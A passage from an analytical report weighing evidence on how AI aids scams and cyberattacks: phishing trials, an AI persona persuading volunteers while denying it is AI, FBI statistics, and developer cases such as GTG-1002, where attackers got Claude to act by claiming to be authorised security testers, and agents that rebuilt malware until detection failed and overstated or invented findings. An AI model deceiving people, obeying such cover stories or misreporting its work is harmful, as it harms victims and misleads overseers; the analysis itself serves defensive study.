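The figures could also be too low, because one developer may see only part of a gang's business. Bank records, cryptocurrency transfers or complaints from victims would be much better evidence. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings about False Witness. These warnings support OpenAI's account of the method but don't establish how much the gang took.

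### An AI partner against a human one

Case studies can't show whether an AI persona wins trust better or worse than the worker it replaces. Gressel and colleagues tested this with 22 volunteers, who each spent a week messaging two new acquaintances on WhatsApp. The volunteers believed that both were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both acquaintances followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

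The AI agent persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 percent (four people). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI partner more, and they sent it most of their messages. Several briefly suspected that it was AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denials.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they chatted as part of their normal jobs. A scammer with months of practice might have done better. The AI also recommended a productivity tool while the humans recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The researchers had asked everyone to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can ignore a stranger's message. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

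The trial is therefore too small and artificial to show that AI is more than twice as effective as a scammer. It is better evidence that AI can build trust, which is most scam workers' job, at least as well as people with brief training. The trial also used models far less capable than current ones.

### Trials of phishing emails

Phishing is easier to test than romance scams, because researchers can send people one email and count how many click. Generic phishing sends everyone the same message, while spear phishing includes details about the recipient. Spear phishing used to require someone to research each target and write each message.

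*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written and human-written phishing emails among about 9,000 university employees. The AI emails could match the human ones but were not personalised. Two studies published in 2026 tested personalised emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues) had 101 participants in four groups. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues) tested such emails on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training.

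| Type of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control or generic | 12% | about 4% |
| Personalised by a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | not tested |

The two studies differ on whether AI matches a skilled person. The smaller one had about 25 people in each group, so chance alone could have moved a result of 54 percent by roughly 20 points either way. Czybik and colleagues had far more participants, but used small open-weight models that were already weaker than the leading commercial ones. They also warned employees in advance about the phishing exercise, which probably reduced the clicks.

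The study is especially useful on labour because it recorded how long the work took. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each personalised email, five on research and two on writing. The AI system took about 45 seconds per email and cost less than three cents. At the study's click rates, the researcher would need about 29 minutes of work to get one click, which would cost $14.50 at a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour. The AI system would need ten emails to get one click, which would cost about 30 cents.

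Cheap emails are most useful to a criminal with many targets. An attacker targeting one company with 100 employees could expect 24 clicks from the human-written emails and only 10 from the AI ones, and might reasonably pay for the extra work. Even after clicking, a victim may refuse to enter a password.

Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. That probably overstates the effect, because everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. Among people with public information who got generic emails, between 3.3 and 7.6 percent clicked, depending on the group. For similar people, personalisation probably came closer to doubling the click rate.

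Employees with the most public information about them clicked on the AI system's phishing emails less often than the others, apparently because the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 American workers. Details that fitted a person's job made an email more convincing, but wrong or vague ones made people suspicious.

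On average, extra detail still helped. Francia and colleagues used four levels of personalisation, from naming the workplace to mentioning a coworker and a shared project. The odds that participants would say they would open the link rose by 28 percent with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. If 20 percent said they would open it at the lowest level, about 34 percent would say so at the highest. But the participants knew the emails were fake, so the survey measured what they thought they would do rather than how they would respond to a real email.

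### How official statistics count AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints in its AI category, with losses of about $893 million. These made up about 2 percent of all complaints to IC3 in 2025 and roughly 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* notes that the report was the first edition in 25 years with a section on AI.

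"AI Related" is a label added to a complaint that also has a crime type. A romance scam with a fake video call would count as a romance scam and could also have the AI label. The label depends on victims recognising AI and mentioning it, as the security news site SecureWorld explains. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-labelled losses, which was less than 8 percent of all reported investment losses.

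SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor, because many victims never learn that a scammer used AI. It probably is a floor for losses from scams that involved AI, although some victims may blame AI for scams that didn't use it. But it isn't a floor for the losses AI caused, because many of these victims might have lost the same money to a scammer without AI.

The label probably also misses the kinds of labour that appear most often in the case studies. A victim may notice a cloned voice or a strange face in a video, but cannot know that ChatGPT translated a message or did the gang's accounts. Someone who had paid one of the fake law firms in False Witness, for example, could have described the whole fraud accurately to the FBI without mentioning AI. IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams like this one in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, according to ASIS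 International, an association for security professionals.

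## Skill: whether novices can now carry out expert attacks

Breaking into a company's network has usually required technical knowledge that takes years to learn, unlike running a scam, which can be done with patience and a script. CyberScoop reports that for decades investigators took a sophisticated operation as a sign of a government and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that they could no longer make this inference because "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

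Its examples were campaigns by a hacktivist, several criminals and a Russian espionage group. The Russian group is weak evidence for the claim, since government spies already have access to specialists.

A case supports the claim only if the attacker lacked the necessary skill, the model supplied it, and the attack worked. If the attacker already had the skill, AI may only have saved time. If the attack never reached a victim, the model may have produced something that looked expert but would have failed against a real target.

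### The ransomware seller

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. In August 2025, Anthropic described a seller in the UK, GTG-5004, who had developed ransomware with Claude and been active on criminal forums since at least January. The seller charged $400 for the basic program, $800 for a kit with a console for managing victims, and $1,200 for a tool that hides programs from security software.

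According to Anthropic, the seller had "limited technical expertise" and seemed unable to write the encryption or fix problems without Claude. The program could encrypt files on a computer and on shared network drives, delete the backup copies that Windows keeps, and avoid some security software. If the seller really was a beginner, Claude supplied nearly all the skill.

The evidence that they were a beginner is how much they depended on Claude, but experts can depend on it too. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude for programming. A chat log records what someone asked for, which may be very different from what they could have done alone, so an expert in a hurry might leave a log much like a beginner's.

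Investigators can sometimes tell the two apart, as they did with the Russian-speaking developer, because the way people ask for things reveals what they know. But evidence from outside the chats, such as programs the seller wrote before using AI, would be much stronger. This problem presumably also affects Anthropic's finding that skill only weakly predicted risk among 832 banned accounts.

Banning an account can roughly test whether its user depended on the model. If the seller couldn't program without Claude, new versions of the ransomware should have stopped or got worse after Anthropic closed the account, unless the seller moved to another model. Anthropic does not report what happened to the business.

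It also doesn't report any victims or how many people bought the ransomware. According to its technical analysis, the program was capable, which is better evidence than the seller's advertisements. A person with little skill therefore probably built a working criminal product, but the case doesn't show a novice carrying out an attack.

### The data-extortion campaign

The harm is much clearer in another case from August 2025. A criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002 used Claude Code in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. They stole data and threatened to publish it, demanding ransoms ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

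Claude Code did much of the work. It searched thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal decide how to enter each network and which data to take, and helped carry out the break-ins and move through the networks. It then sorted the stolen records, analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a separate ransom note.

But the criminal doesn't look like a novice. They gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with their preferred methods, a system for ranking targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic's published reconstruction of the file includes a seven-step checklist for each new network. This suggests that they had broken into networks before, although a beginner could have copied the checklist from a guide or asked a model to write it.

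Anthropic says that GTG-2002's attacks would have been "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to carry out by hand. This is mainly a claim about labour, and the case supports it well. Anthropic never says that GTG-2002 lacked skill, and this was most likely an experienced criminal who used AI to do the work of a team.

The same report describes a Chinese group with expertise in Windows, Linux, websites and databases. Over nine months, the group used Claude at almost every stage of a campaign against Vietnam, and it appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers and government databases. So among the hacking cases Anthropic published that August, the most serious harm came from attackers who were skilled or probably skilled. The ransomware seller, who probably wasn't skilled, had no known victims.

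### The lone hacktivist

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who broke into at least 14 of 42 targets in spring 2026, is a stronger case because one person did so much damage. The hacktivist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of political donors and party members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from children. A platform for managing political campaigns lost about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

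The hacktivist then built a search engine called "fafsearch" and loaded it with this material and tens of millions of rows from other breaches. The attack clearly worked, and the hacktivist published the search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

It is also fairly clear that Claude helped the hacktivist develop and debug a way into sites running WordPress, a common program for building websites. The method worked on at least four sites. AI agents scouted the targets, reviewed code, and checked the findings of different AI models.

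The hacktivist's skill before using AI is unknown. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled groups, often working for governments, that stay inside a network for a long time. But it gives no evidence of that earlier skill, such as previous attacks or failed attempts. The hacktivist may have been a beginner or a professional programmer with a political grievance.

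Some of what they built suggests experience. They had their own program for finding exposed API keys and a framework for managing groups of AI agents. They also had agents vet one another's findings, as someone might do after learning how often models are wrong. Building good scaffolding takes skill, and a person with that skill may not need much help with the rest of an attack.

On the other hand, Claude may have written most of the scaffolding, or even suggested building it. The hacktivist also used publicly available attack frameworks, which Anthropic says give anyone who downloads them much of the same scaffolding. If these frameworks keep improving, building such scaffolding, which looks like an impressive skill in 2026, could soon require only installing a program.

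Without a history for GTG-50029, none of the three cases fully establishes the claim. Other cases in the September 2026 report have similar gaps. Two members of the Changsha espionage group were undergraduates, but one had interned at a security company. The ShinyHunters affiliates were closer to novices, because they often didn't understand the systems they had entered, but they clearly knew how to find stolen passwords and make money from them.

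### What people still contribute

Experiments give better evidence that a model can supply the skill. In the RAND follow-up, an AI agent given simple prompts solved even the challenges that almost nobody had finished before, although it had a defined goal and faced no defenders.

The trial by Yu and colleagues was closer to a real intrusion, because the testers had to decide what to attack and when to give up. All 20 testers with AI began by handing the whole job to the agent. They then stepped in 1,131 times in total, or about 57 times each over eight hours. About half of those times, they told the agent what to do next.

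Some of them depended on experience. One tester noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should, which a beginner might have missed, and asked the agent to find out why. The agent found the problem, changed its approach and eventually took full control of a machine on the internal network.

Another tester saw that the agent had stalled on one website and sent it to a different one, which led into the internal network. When the agent worked alone, it stayed on the first website. It recorded 22 valid weaknesses in the outer part of the network but got no further.

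Other interventions needed only persistence, such as telling the agent to keep looking after it had run out of ideas. The agent also helped the testers, for example by correcting one who had misread how the network was connected. A determined beginner might therefore do quite well with the same agent, but the trial didn't compare beginners with experts, so it can't show this.

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing. Of the 159 who used AI for it, 87 percent said they had to intervene at least sometimes. Only 38 percent of those who answered thought AI could work alone or with limited checking in the stage after the initial break-in. The respondents were volunteers and nearly all answered from China, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

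### Whether novices needed the help

The strongest evidence against Anthropic's claim comes from criminals' conversations. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) identified almost 98,000 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025 in a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They analysed about 3,200 of these threads closely.

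They found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program. Beginners got little out of them compared with the ready-made scripts that criminals have shared for decades. Forum users often warned that someone who doesn't understand code won't know which part has broken or how to ask the model to fix it. By late 2024, users were also complaining that ways to get past a model's safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week.

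Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of technical skill wasn't holding most criminals back in the first place. Since the 2000s, specialists have sold access to hacked systems and rented out attack tools, often with customer support. Someone who wants to commit a common cybercrime can buy most of what they need. Running the business is harder, and involves managing customers, avoiding detection and turning the proceeds into usable money.

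Measuring uplift for a novice therefore means comparing a novice who has AI with one who has bought a tool, rather than with one who has nothing. Anyone with $400 could have bought GTG-5004's ransomware without knowing how to program, but they could have bought ransomware from somebody else before Claude existed. AI seems to have helped one more seller enter an existing market, which matters less than creating a new one.

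The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out private groups and government hackers, and people with a profitable method may keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but they would expect real gains to produce a trade in new tools and guides, and they found little sign of one. That expectation is reasonable for criminals who want money, but less so for someone like GTG-50029, who had a political aim and no need for customers.

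The study could also have missed recent improvements in the models, so the researchers took another sample that ran to July 2026. They found that forum users had widely adopted Claude for coding since January, much as legitimate programmers had. Forum users still used it mainly for general programming, and newcomers still complained that it took expertise to get anything useful. This part of the study has less evidence behind it, with 575 threads analysed closely.

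A ready-made script works only on the systems its author had in mind. AI might remove this limit, because a model can examine an unfamiliar system and adapt to it. Anthropic argues that unusual or obscure set-ups therefore no longer protect their owners. Attackers with a specific target, such as a particular political party, would probably gain more from AI than criminals who will take money from anyone. They have to deal with whatever software the target uses, while the criminals can look for victims whose systems suit an existing script.

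The reverse-engineering study that EURECOM summarised partly supports this, since AI brought novices up to the level of experts at understanding unfamiliar software. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) lists the study's default model as GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Current models could probably help novices more, but understanding a program is only one part of an attack.

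### Familiar methods and cheap labour

The attacks in Anthropic's September 2026 report were mostly not technically new. Anthropic calls them familiar and lists stolen passwords, out-of-date equipment, exposed services and phishing among the methods. They stood out for how many victims a few people could handle at once. "Sophisticated" in the claim therefore partly means large and well organised, and one person could run a large campaign of simple attacks.

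Many of these attacks would fail against basic defences such as installing updates promptly, closing unused services, and requiring a second proof of identity at login. But GTG-50029 got into WordPress sites through a previously undocumented flaw, so the owners probably had no update to install.

Many organisations lack basic defences but have been safe because skilled intruders chose more valuable targets. They lose that protection when attacks take less labour. If AI reduces a break-in from 40 hours of work to two hours of supervision, an intruder can attack 20 organisations in a week instead of only the most valuable one. The other 19 might be charities, schools or local party branches with old websites and nobody in charge of security.

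This is a good reason to expect more harm from familiar methods, but it isn't evidence that novices can carry out expert attacks. Cheap labour can make an attack worthwhile without making the attacker more skilled. The intruder in the example could be an expert, and the 19 extra victims would suffer just as much.

### New attackers or faster ones

AI can increase the number of break-ins by enabling new attackers or by making existing ones faster. If 100 skilled intruders each broke into two organisations a month, there would be 200 break-ins a month. If AI doubled their pace, the total would rise to 400. It would also rise to 400 if the experts' pace stayed the same and AI enabled 2,000 beginners to each carry out one break-in every ten months.

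The two situations call for different responses. Banning one of the faster experts from a model would prevent two break-ins a month, because the expert could still carry out the others by hand. Banning a beginner would stop that person completely, but would prevent an average of only 0.1 break-ins a month. A developer would have to ban 20 beginners to prevent as many break-ins as it would by banning one expert. These figures assume that nobody who is banned switches to another model.

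There is much more evidence that AI speeds up experts than that it creates new attackers. The evidence on experts includes a controlled trial, the Chinese campaign against Vietnam and probably GTG-2002. The evidence for new attackers consists mainly of tests without defenders, a ransomware seller with no known victims and a hacktivist with no known past. AI is quite plausibly producing some new attackers, particularly as agents improve, but the published cases can't show how many. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

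Some security specialists think the skill barrier is already falling. Martin cites David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google. Agranovich compares AI to the commercial spyware industry, which sold state-grade capabilities to customers who could never have built them. The supplier did the difficult work, so the customers didn't have to become experts. The comparison fits AI agents well, although a spyware company has few customers and can know who they are.

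Whether an attacker is a novice may not matter much to investigators. An experienced criminal working alone with AI can also produce an operation that looks like a government team's work, so Anthropic is probably right that sophistication is now a poor clue to who is responsible. Anthropic suggests looking at intent instead. For example, GTG-50029 put stolen personal data online in searchable form, while the Russian spies quietly studied stolen drone technology.

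## Autonomy: how much of an attack AI carried out itself

One person's operation can look like a government team's only if AI does much of the work a team would do. Autonomy describes what share of an operation's decisions AI makes without a human, and what kind. The kind matters as much as the share, because an agent may decide thousands of times which command to run next while a person decides only once which company to attack.

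Autonomy also requires an agent to choose its next step based on what it finds. A scheduled program that copies files every night with nobody watching is automated but not autonomous, because it follows fixed instructions.

### From adviser to orchestrator

In the cases that developers describe, a model usually has one of three roles.

| Role | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
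| Adviser | Answers questions and writes code | Carry out the attack |
| Operator | Runs commands and reacts to the results | Choose each target and direct the work |
| Orchestrator | Divides a goal into tasks, gives them to other agents and decides what to do next | Set the goal, approve some steps and review the results |

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) proposes a finer scale of six levels, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At Level 0, people have no tools. At Level 2, a language model helps with planning but people carry out the plan. At Level 5, which was still an aspiration in mid-2025, AI handles every task in all conditions.

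The same product can take any of these roles, so its name is weak evidence of how autonomous an attack was. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, rates each incident by the authority the agent actually exercised, not the authority its maker advertises. In one incident, a coding agent issued several consequential commands without asking for approval. The registry rates this incident semi-autonomous because a user had given the agent the coding task. By the same standard, an attacker who used Claude Code may have run an autonomous operation or just wanted help with a script.

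### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the case that started the public debate about autonomous attacks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, GTG-1002, using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. GTG-1002 later received the highest risk score among the 832 banned accounts.

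Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified about the case under oath to Congress that December. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham said Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, based on the network the attackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets and their working schedule, which included Chinese lunch breaks and public holidays.

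The attackers built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. They told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
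| Break-in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and tested where they worked | Reviewed them and authorised their use |
| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Record-keeping | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed their access on to other teams |

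The operators needed to give the work little attention, judging by Anthropic's timings for two parts of it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it. People therefore contributed about 1 to 14 percent of the combined working time.

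Anthropic estimated in its shorter announcement of the case that humans had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that "the human here has become the supervisor".

### How Anthropic reached 80 to 90 percent

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. It based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, the framework made thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it produced, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

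This is strong evidence that nobody was typing each request, but it doesn't show what percentage of the attack AI carried out itself. Anthropic didn't publish a count of the steps or a formula for the percentage. It also had to correct its announcement a day later, because the first version claimed "thousands of requests per second".

The company also described its measure in several ways. Its report gives the humans' 10 to 20 percent as a share of "total effort", while Graham's written testimony counts tasks. Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. That would make Claude's share ten out of 11, or 91 percent, which is close to the 80 to 90 percent implied by the report, but it measures the labour the model replaced rather than the decisions it made.

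The percentage of steps an AI performs also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Suppose an agent performs 90 of an attack's 100 steps and a person performs the other ten. If the agent's software splits each of the agent's steps into ten smaller ones, the agent's share rises to 900 of 910 steps, or about 99 percent, even though the person does as much as before.

The percentage also doesn't show which steps mattered. If the operators had withheld their approval, most of the attacks would have stopped at reconnaissance. Anthropic's account of who decided what at each stage is therefore much better evidence of autonomy than the percentage. It shows that the model had great freedom to choose its methods but very little say in the aims.

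### Errors that slowed the attackers down

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check every result it claimed, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Errors do more damage in a long attack because each stage depends on the ones before it. An agent with a 90 percent chance of getting each of six stages right will complete all six only 53 percent of the time. If a person catches enough mistakes to raise that chance to 98 percent, the agent will complete all six 89 percent of the time. The operators' reviews may therefore have contributed much more than their short duration suggests.

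Some errors are easy to catch without a person. For example, an agent can check whether a password works by trying to log in. It is much harder to check automatically whether a document is secret or useful to an intelligence agency, which may be one reason GTG-1002's operators kept the final decision about what to steal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) listed other common failures, including running irrelevant commands, losing track of an operation's progress and getting stuck on simple errors. It concluded that nobody had yet reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish.

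By July, agents seemed much better at recovering from errors. CyberScoop reports that the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack in which an agent hit an error and deployed corrected code 31 seconds later. Sysdig concluded that the attack was "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making".

Other errors help investigators. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed a campaign by a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent had accidentally started a file server in its home directory. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, this gave the researchers an unusually complete view of the operation. A careful human might have made the same mistake, but an operator who has stopped watching the agent can't correct such mistakes in time.

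### The dispute over GTG-1002

Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Their main complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, so other defenders couldn't use it to look for the same group. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic didn't answer requests for technical information. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's account with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier about a different group, believed to have links to China. Volexity also concluded that the group it studied used language models, but it included indicators of compromise.

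Graham told Congress that Anthropic had notified affected organisations, collected indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI companies. This partly answers the complaint, since the partners could look for the attackers on their own systems, but it gave the public nothing to check. The campaign now has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' methods, but the entry relies on Anthropic's account and so doesn't confirm it.

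Critics also pointed out that the attackers used common tools. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Anthropic had acknowledged in its own report that the attackers' framework was built almost entirely around free, publicly available security tools. The critics' point is a good objection to any claim that the techniques were new, but it has little bearing on autonomy, which depends on whether a person or a model decides where to point the tools and what to do with the results.

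The low success rate is a more serious problem for Anthropic's interpretation. Most of the 30 or so attacks failed, and Ars Technica asked whether people using traditional methods would have broken into more of the targets. There is no comparable campaign without AI to settle the question. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, took the opposite view at a conference in March 2026, where his reaction was that the operation had worked, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). If the victims were worth spying on, a handful of break-ins is a good result for a few people who spent minutes on each target, though it would be a poor one for a team that spent months.

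Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why attackers could get models to do what they wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else struggled. The question was reasonable in November 2025, but other professionals were soon reporting good results too. At the December hearing, the security investor Michael Coates cited a Stanford test in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten human participants on a live network, and 82 percent of the weaknesses it reported were valid. Such results make Anthropic's account more plausible, though they don't prove that this campaign happened as described.

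Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. His accusation is about the company's motives, which are a separate question from whether the evidence is sound.

Other companies' investigations provided the best answer to the critics. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes China-aligned groups whose AI agents explored victims' networks and collected credentials autonomously. Sysdig based its conclusion about the ransomware on the attack itself, including code that contained plain-language descriptions of its objectives. Investigators can tell from such traces that a model was adapting to what it found, but they can seldom tell what instructions a person had given it beforehand. Anthropic could see both the instructions and the results, but only for its own model.

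Together, these reports make it very likely that AI agents can run most of the steps in a real intrusion. They don't confirm the figure of 80 to 90 percent, and outsiders still can't check which organisations GTG-1002 broke into.

### GTG-20006 and the malware that agents rebuilt

By September 2026, Anthropic was describing operations in which people did even less of the routine work. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had prepared workflows for AI agents that built malware, set up phishing and watched for successful break-ins. Its plans, reconnaissance and attacks involved more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. For much of this work, the human operator stepped in mainly to improve the agents' written instructions.

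The clearest example was how the group's agents rebuilt its malware when security products recognised it. They kept changing and retesting it until nothing detected it, then prepared the new version for live attacks. The agents could go through many rounds of this without human approval, whereas GTG-1002's operators had approved each move to a more serious stage of an attack.

This task suits an agent because the result is easy to check. If a security product still detects the malicious file, the agent has failed and can try again, whereas a false claim to have found a state secret is harder to catch. This helps explain how a group could rely on agents here even though models still make things up. Autonomy is likely to advance fastest in the parts of an attack that have a clear automatic test.

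Anthropic argues that such a system shifts the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory", but its argument mainly concerns detection that looks for known features of a file. Defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program suddenly copying every saved password, and new code that behaves the same way may still trigger an alarm. Also, the agents could test only against the products the group had access to, and a victim might use a different one.

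Outside evidence supports part of this case. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that redirected people using hotel Wi-Fi to fake login pages and malware. Anthropic identifies this as the method GTG-20006 used. Microsoft attributed the campaign to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, the group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft observed the attackers using AI "to support a significant portion of these operations" and rapidly changing their main malware. It also published a server address and malware details that other defenders could look for, which Anthropic had not done for GTG-1002.

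Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the two accounts aren't fully independent. Microsoft also didn't describe agents rebuilding malware by themselves. One finding suggests that people were still doing a good deal of the work. The attackers had a control panel with separate accounts for several operators, who could browse a victim's files, take screenshots and run commands. A fully autonomous operation would have little use for such a panel.

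Anthropic also puts GTG-20006 in the middle of its range of autonomy, because a human chose each target. Other parts of the operation ran without a human, such as scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access to accounts. Renewing access on a schedule is closer to automation than to autonomy, and criminals could write programs to do it long before language models existed.

### Who chose the targets

Anthropic's first caveat to its account of growing autonomy is that people are still heavily involved in the decisions that matter most to them: choosing targets, reviewing results and turning what they steal into money. GTG-50020, the criminal actor that attacked about 30 AI companies, let its agents run some attacks unsupervised, but its operator kept a file for each target that set out what the agents should work on.

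The campaign that Unit 42 analysed is an exception. The operator sent one instruction over the messaging app Telegram, and the agent did the rest. It judged its first plan unpromising because only 84 suitable systems were online. Without being told to, it then surveyed ten families of software, weighed how serious each flaw was against how many organisations used the product, and chose a new target.

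The exception makes sense if the attacker didn't care who the victims were. Spies usually want information from a particular ministry or company, so they have a strong reason to choose their own targets. A criminal who will take money from anyone loses little by letting an agent pick the easiest victims. Humans may therefore keep choosing the targets in espionage long after opportunistic criminals have left that choice to agents.

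In November 2026, Google reported what it called the first fully automated cyberattack, carried out by Russian-speaking hackers using a system called "exploit_agent". Otto (2026) writes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave plenty of traces for investigators. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* adds that the hackers targeted France. Anthropic had claimed a first for GTG-1002 a year earlier, and Sysdig had claimed one for its ransomware case in July. These claims are compatible only because each company counts something slightly different: Anthropic an attack with little human involvement, Sysdig ransomware run by an agent, and Google an attack with no human involvement.

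More cases of autonomous attacks are appearing. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that in December the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent searching for credentials to its cloud systems, and that related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies.

Removing the last human decisions from an attack may change little when the attacker has few targets. In Anthropic's two examples from GTG-1002, approving a break-in and a theft took a person seven to 30 minutes in total. One supervisor could therefore approve both steps for 16 to 68 targets in an eight-hour day, and GTG-1002 had only about 30. Checking the AI's false claims would take extra time, but the need for human approval probably didn't limit the campaign. Full autonomy would matter more to an attacker who had thousands of possible victims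 or wanted the attack to continue overnight.

### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic's second caveat is that autonomy and harm are separate matters. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but the damage also depends on who the victims are, what the attackers take and how they use it. In several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic described in September 2026, a human directed every step.

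One of the most autonomous systems in the same report did comparatively little direct damage. The espionage group in Changsha had 13 AI agents that ran on a schedule, with no human involved, and collected material such as military publications and government contract notices, much of it already public. A person typing every command themselves could do far more harm with one stolen password to a hospital's network.

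## Novelty: whether attackers gained new methods

An attack that AI carries out by itself may still consist of familiar steps. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that none of the hacking operations in its report had "depended on some entirely novel technique". Four months earlier, Google had announced that criminals had apparently used AI to find and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic was referring to techniques and Google to a flaw.

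A technique can be new to all attackers or only to a particular one, as when Windows specialists learn to attack cloud services. An old technique can also become much faster or cheaper, which may do more damage than a clever new one that only one group can use.

### Productivity gains

At first, AI developers mostly found that AI made old techniques faster. In January 2025, according to TechTarget, Google reported that Gemini had given hackers some productivity gains but no novel capabilities. That October, OpenAI similarly found "no evidence of new tactics" in its hacking cases. Across all kinds of operations, it saw threat actors adding AI to existing workflows instead of designing new ones around it.

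In one OpenAI case, Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to fix their malware. OpenAI considered them competent but unsophisticated. They discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's traffic, but protected it with a single key that never changed.

OpenAI judged novelty partly by whether its models had given attackers anything they couldn't have found in public sources. This is a reasonable test of whether a technique is new to the world, but it can miss techniques that are new to the attackers, who may not have been able to follow the public instructions on their own.

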